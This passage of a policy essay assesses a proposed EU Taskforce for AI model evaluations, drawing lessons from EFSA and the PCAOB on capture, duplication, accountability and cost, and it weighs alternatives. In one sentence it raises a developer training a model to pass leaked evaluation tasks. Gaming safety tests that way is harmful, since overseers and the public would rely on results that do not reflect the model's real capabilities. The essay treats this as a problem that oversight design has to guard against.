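Standards also create work for evaluators, and Paskov and colleagues worry that this could discourage newcomers and experiments. Food and feed industry groups made a similar complaint about EFSA in FoodDrinkEurope's *Open letter* (2025), which called for reform of the agency. Ingredients Network's *Agri-food stakeholders call for EFSA overhaul* reports that they objected to a "significantly increased administrative burden" and to complex guidance that they thought added little to safety. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, but their complaint may still be valid.

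There is better research on auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Congress passed the law that created the PCAOB. On average, they were of lower quality than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients then got better audits. So a burden that drives firms away can improve the quality of the remaining work. But the market for AI evaluations is much smaller. If the weakest three of ten capable evaluators left, providers might still have to wait months for a test.

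As a partial remedy, Paskov and colleagues propose that the Taskforce identify evaluations that should have no standard. Clearer standards can also reduce work. In 2022, EFSA simplified its guidance on food enzymes and gave applicants an easier tool for estimating how much of an enzyme people eat. De Sèze and Vagenende (2026), in *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment*, report that EFSA then had to pause its assessment deadlines less often and finished its assessments faster. Both work for EFSA, and other changes may have contributed, but it makes sense that applicants send fewer incomplete files when they understand what to send.

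Good standards can also make people feel safer than they are. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion about two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023. An auditor judges whether the accounts are fair, not whether the bank will survive, but depositors may not know the difference. Similarly, a Taskforce might certify that a company had properly tested its model's hacking ability, and the public might take this to mean that the model was safe.

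The paper does not answer this objection directly and concedes that the effect of standards would be hard to measure. The PCAOB's practice suggests one answer, which is to publish how often inspections find serious faults. A rate of 39% is useful because it warns readers against too much confidence. The Taskforce could publish a similar rate for evaluations and state on every approval what the test did not cover, though companies could still quote only the good parts.

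### Capture, duplication and blame

Paskov and colleagues mention capture by industry as a standard problem but propose no remedy. It has happened even to the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which has strong legal powers. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, so the firm had a chance to tidy up those files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating in staff exams. An AI company that knew which 40 tasks a Taskforce would run could train its model to pass them, and would gain more from the leak than KPMG did.

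Influence can also be open and legal. In its letter, the food industry argued that EFSA's panels lacked expertise in food technology, and it wanted industry experts to review EFSA's guidance. When the Commission consulted the public about EFSA in 2025, 59 of the 188 replies came from industry, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). Companies know things that regulators need. A reasonable compromise is to let them comment publicly on drafts but not vote, and to make Taskforce staff wait a year or two before joining a company whose tests they have checked.

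Politicians can also put pressure on an independent body. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate dropped the plan. A body set up by law is better protected than one that works under a contract, but lawmakers can still change that law.

Duplication is a bigger danger in the EU's system for overseeing AI than in any of the four cases, because the AI Office already has contractors for five kinds of risk. EFSA can draw on 361 national organisations, but in June 2026 the French member of its board still called for earlier coordination to avoid doing the same work twice. Under the French proposal, EFSA, national agencies and the officials who use the advice would agree on priorities before anyone issues a formal request. The AI Office, the Panel and a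 Taskforce could do this with a short list of planned tests. Repeating a test on purpose can be valuable because the second team may find an error, but if two teams build the same test without knowing it, the money spent on one of them is wasted.

More bodies also make it harder to know who is to blame. When a company applies to renew a pesticide's approval, one member state checks whether the file is complete and makes a first assessment, EFSA organises the scientific review, and the Commission and member states decide. If the renewal is years late, each can blame the others. EFSA correctly told two politicians that the member state in charge was responsible for rejecting incomplete files, but that does not help someone who wants a dangerous pesticide off the market.

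The remedy is to record who is handling each file and since when. EFSA now has a live dashboard that shows, among other things, how long its scientists have waited for applicants. If the AI Office published similar figures for tests, Parliament could see whether the provider, the Taskforce, the Panel or the Office itself had caused a delay. Naming authors would also help, because when a body's members share responsibility for all its work, there can be no one who is accountable for a particular part.

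### Is a separate body worth the cost?

The strongest evidence that more technical staff can help also comes from pesticide regulation. EFSA told the politicians that about 50 extra experts could have a "transformative impact" on the backlog of renewals, and that better files from companies could help prevent new delays. According to PAN Europe's *Omnibus*, EFSA estimated that clearing the backlog this way would take about three years, compared with eight under the Commission's plan. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides and opposes the Commission's plan, and EFSA has an interest in a bigger budget, so the estimate deserves some caution.

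Fifty experts would cost €7.5 million a year, assuming €150,000 each, the figure used earlier for the AI Office's contractors. That is not much for clearing the backlog five years sooner. But the experts would work within the existing system, so this benefit supports hiring more people, which the Commission could do without creating another body.

The same holds for AI. Suppose a Taskforce of 20 specialists cost €3 million a year. If a wrongful restriction based on a flawed test cost a provider and its customers €30 million, the Taskforce would pay for itself by preventing one every ten years. If a missed danger cost €3 billion, the Taskforce would only need to reduce the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. Almost any competent team could meet that standard, including 20 new AI Office employees.

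A separate body therefore has to offer something the AI Office's own staff cannot, and the best candidate is a different point of view. Suppose the Office's tests contain ten flaws and its own reviewers find six. A second internal team might find only one of the remaining four, because its members share their colleagues' training and assumptions. Outsiders might find two or three. These numbers are guesses, but people often miss errors in their own writing for a similar reason.

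This advantage is large for checking tests but small for building them, since a hacking benchmark works equally well whether the Office or a Taskforce employs its engineers. Separation also requires another secretariat, more declarations of interest, more contracts, and time spent explaining things to people in a different building. On these grounds alone, the case for a separate body is good for audits but weak for routine engineering.

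### Alternatives to a Taskforce

Paskov and colleagues list five other approaches, which they think could complement a Taskforce or replace it.

**Regulating outcomes** means punishing harm instead of prescribing tests. It works well for frequent, visible harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, because regulators can count the cases, but it works badly for disasters that cause more damage than the company could pay for. Suppose a €200 million safeguard would halve a 2% yearly chance of an accident that causes €50 billion of damage. The safeguard would save society an average of €500 million a year. But if the company could pay only €10 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save the company only €100 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. Outcome rules could replace some standards for minor risks, but for systemic risks they can only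 complement testing.

**Mandatory information sharing** would give regulators and researchers more detail about companies' models and tests. The Act and the Code already require some of this. More disclosure would complement a Taskforce by making its work easier, but someone would still have to read the files. EFSA can legally demand data, but it still spends a large part of each assessment waiting for it.

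**Rewards for finding flaws** could attract people who would never join a committee. The AI Office might offer €20,000 for each confirmed flaw in a published test. If 300 people each sent in a report that took four hours to check, the Office would need 1,200 hours, or most of one employee's working year, before paying any rewards. That could still be good value. However, people seeking rewards look where flaws are easy to find, and an unclaimed reward may only mean that nobody looked. Rewards could replace some random checks but not a planned audit, and they would not work for tests that have to stay secret.

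**Shared testing infrastructure** could take over most of the Taskforce's work on portability and part of its work on reproducibility, though people would still have to judge whether a test measures the right thing. If every evaluator used the same well-maintained software, anyone could rerun a test, and the software could enforce basic rules such as recording every attempt. The Commission is already paying for software and cloud services to test AI agents. In November 2026, the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors called for Europe to strengthen its evaluation infrastructure and its ability to assess AI independently of its developers.

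**Standards from the research community** are the closest substitute for the Taskforce's standard-setting. Researchers have already written a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests and helped to build Inspect, the shared testing software, without waiting for an EU body. They can also update their work in weeks. But academics often stop maintaining their work after publishing it, and companies can ignore a standard that no regulator has adopted. The AI Office could address both problems by paying a few maintainers and stating in its guidance which versions it accepts.

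None of the five would give anyone the right to inspect the AI Office's own tests. Public test software and rewards would help outsiders find mistakes in whatever the Office chose to publish, but an auditor also needs the unpublished logs.
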